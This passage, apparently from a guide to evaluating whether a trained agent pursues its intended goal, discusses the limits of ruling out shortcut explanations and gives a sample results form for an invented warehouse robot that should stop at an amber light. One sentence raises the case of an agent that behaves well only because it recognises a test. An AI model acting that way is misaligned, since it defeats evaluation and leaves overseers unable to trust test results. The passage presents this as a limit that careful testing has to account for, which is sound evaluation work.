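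The calculation also compares only the explanations that the tester has listed. A robot that seeks anything brown would find a moved cardboard box as easily as one that seeks the box itself, so the tester has to add a brown decoy to tell the two apart. An agent that behaves well only because it recognises a test would pass all of these tests, as described in the previous section. Strong evidence against one shortcut therefore makes it more likely that the agent has the intended goal, but does not prove it.

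### A short form for the result

A tester can use a short form to state what they did and how far the result extends. This one continues the invented example of the warehouse robot that should stop at an amber light, with some new details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Software version 2.3, one trained network, front camera only |
| Factors | Floor texture, shelf contents, room lighting |
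| Ranges | 40 floors, 25 sets of shelf contents, light levels measured at the site over one week |
| Number of runs | 400 pairs with the warning light off, 200 single runs with it on |
| Invariance result | Drove on correctly in all 400 default runs and 388 altered ones |
| Held-out factors | Dust on the lens: drove on correctly in 91 of 100 further runs with the light off |
| Sensitivity results | Stopped for the amber light in 120 of 200 runs |
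| Conditions not covered | Wet floors, people on foot, broken warning lights, any run in a real warehouse |

The entries support a claim about driving past safe crossings in simulation under these three factors. The robot missed the warning in 80 of 200 runs, so the entries don't support using it near forklifts.
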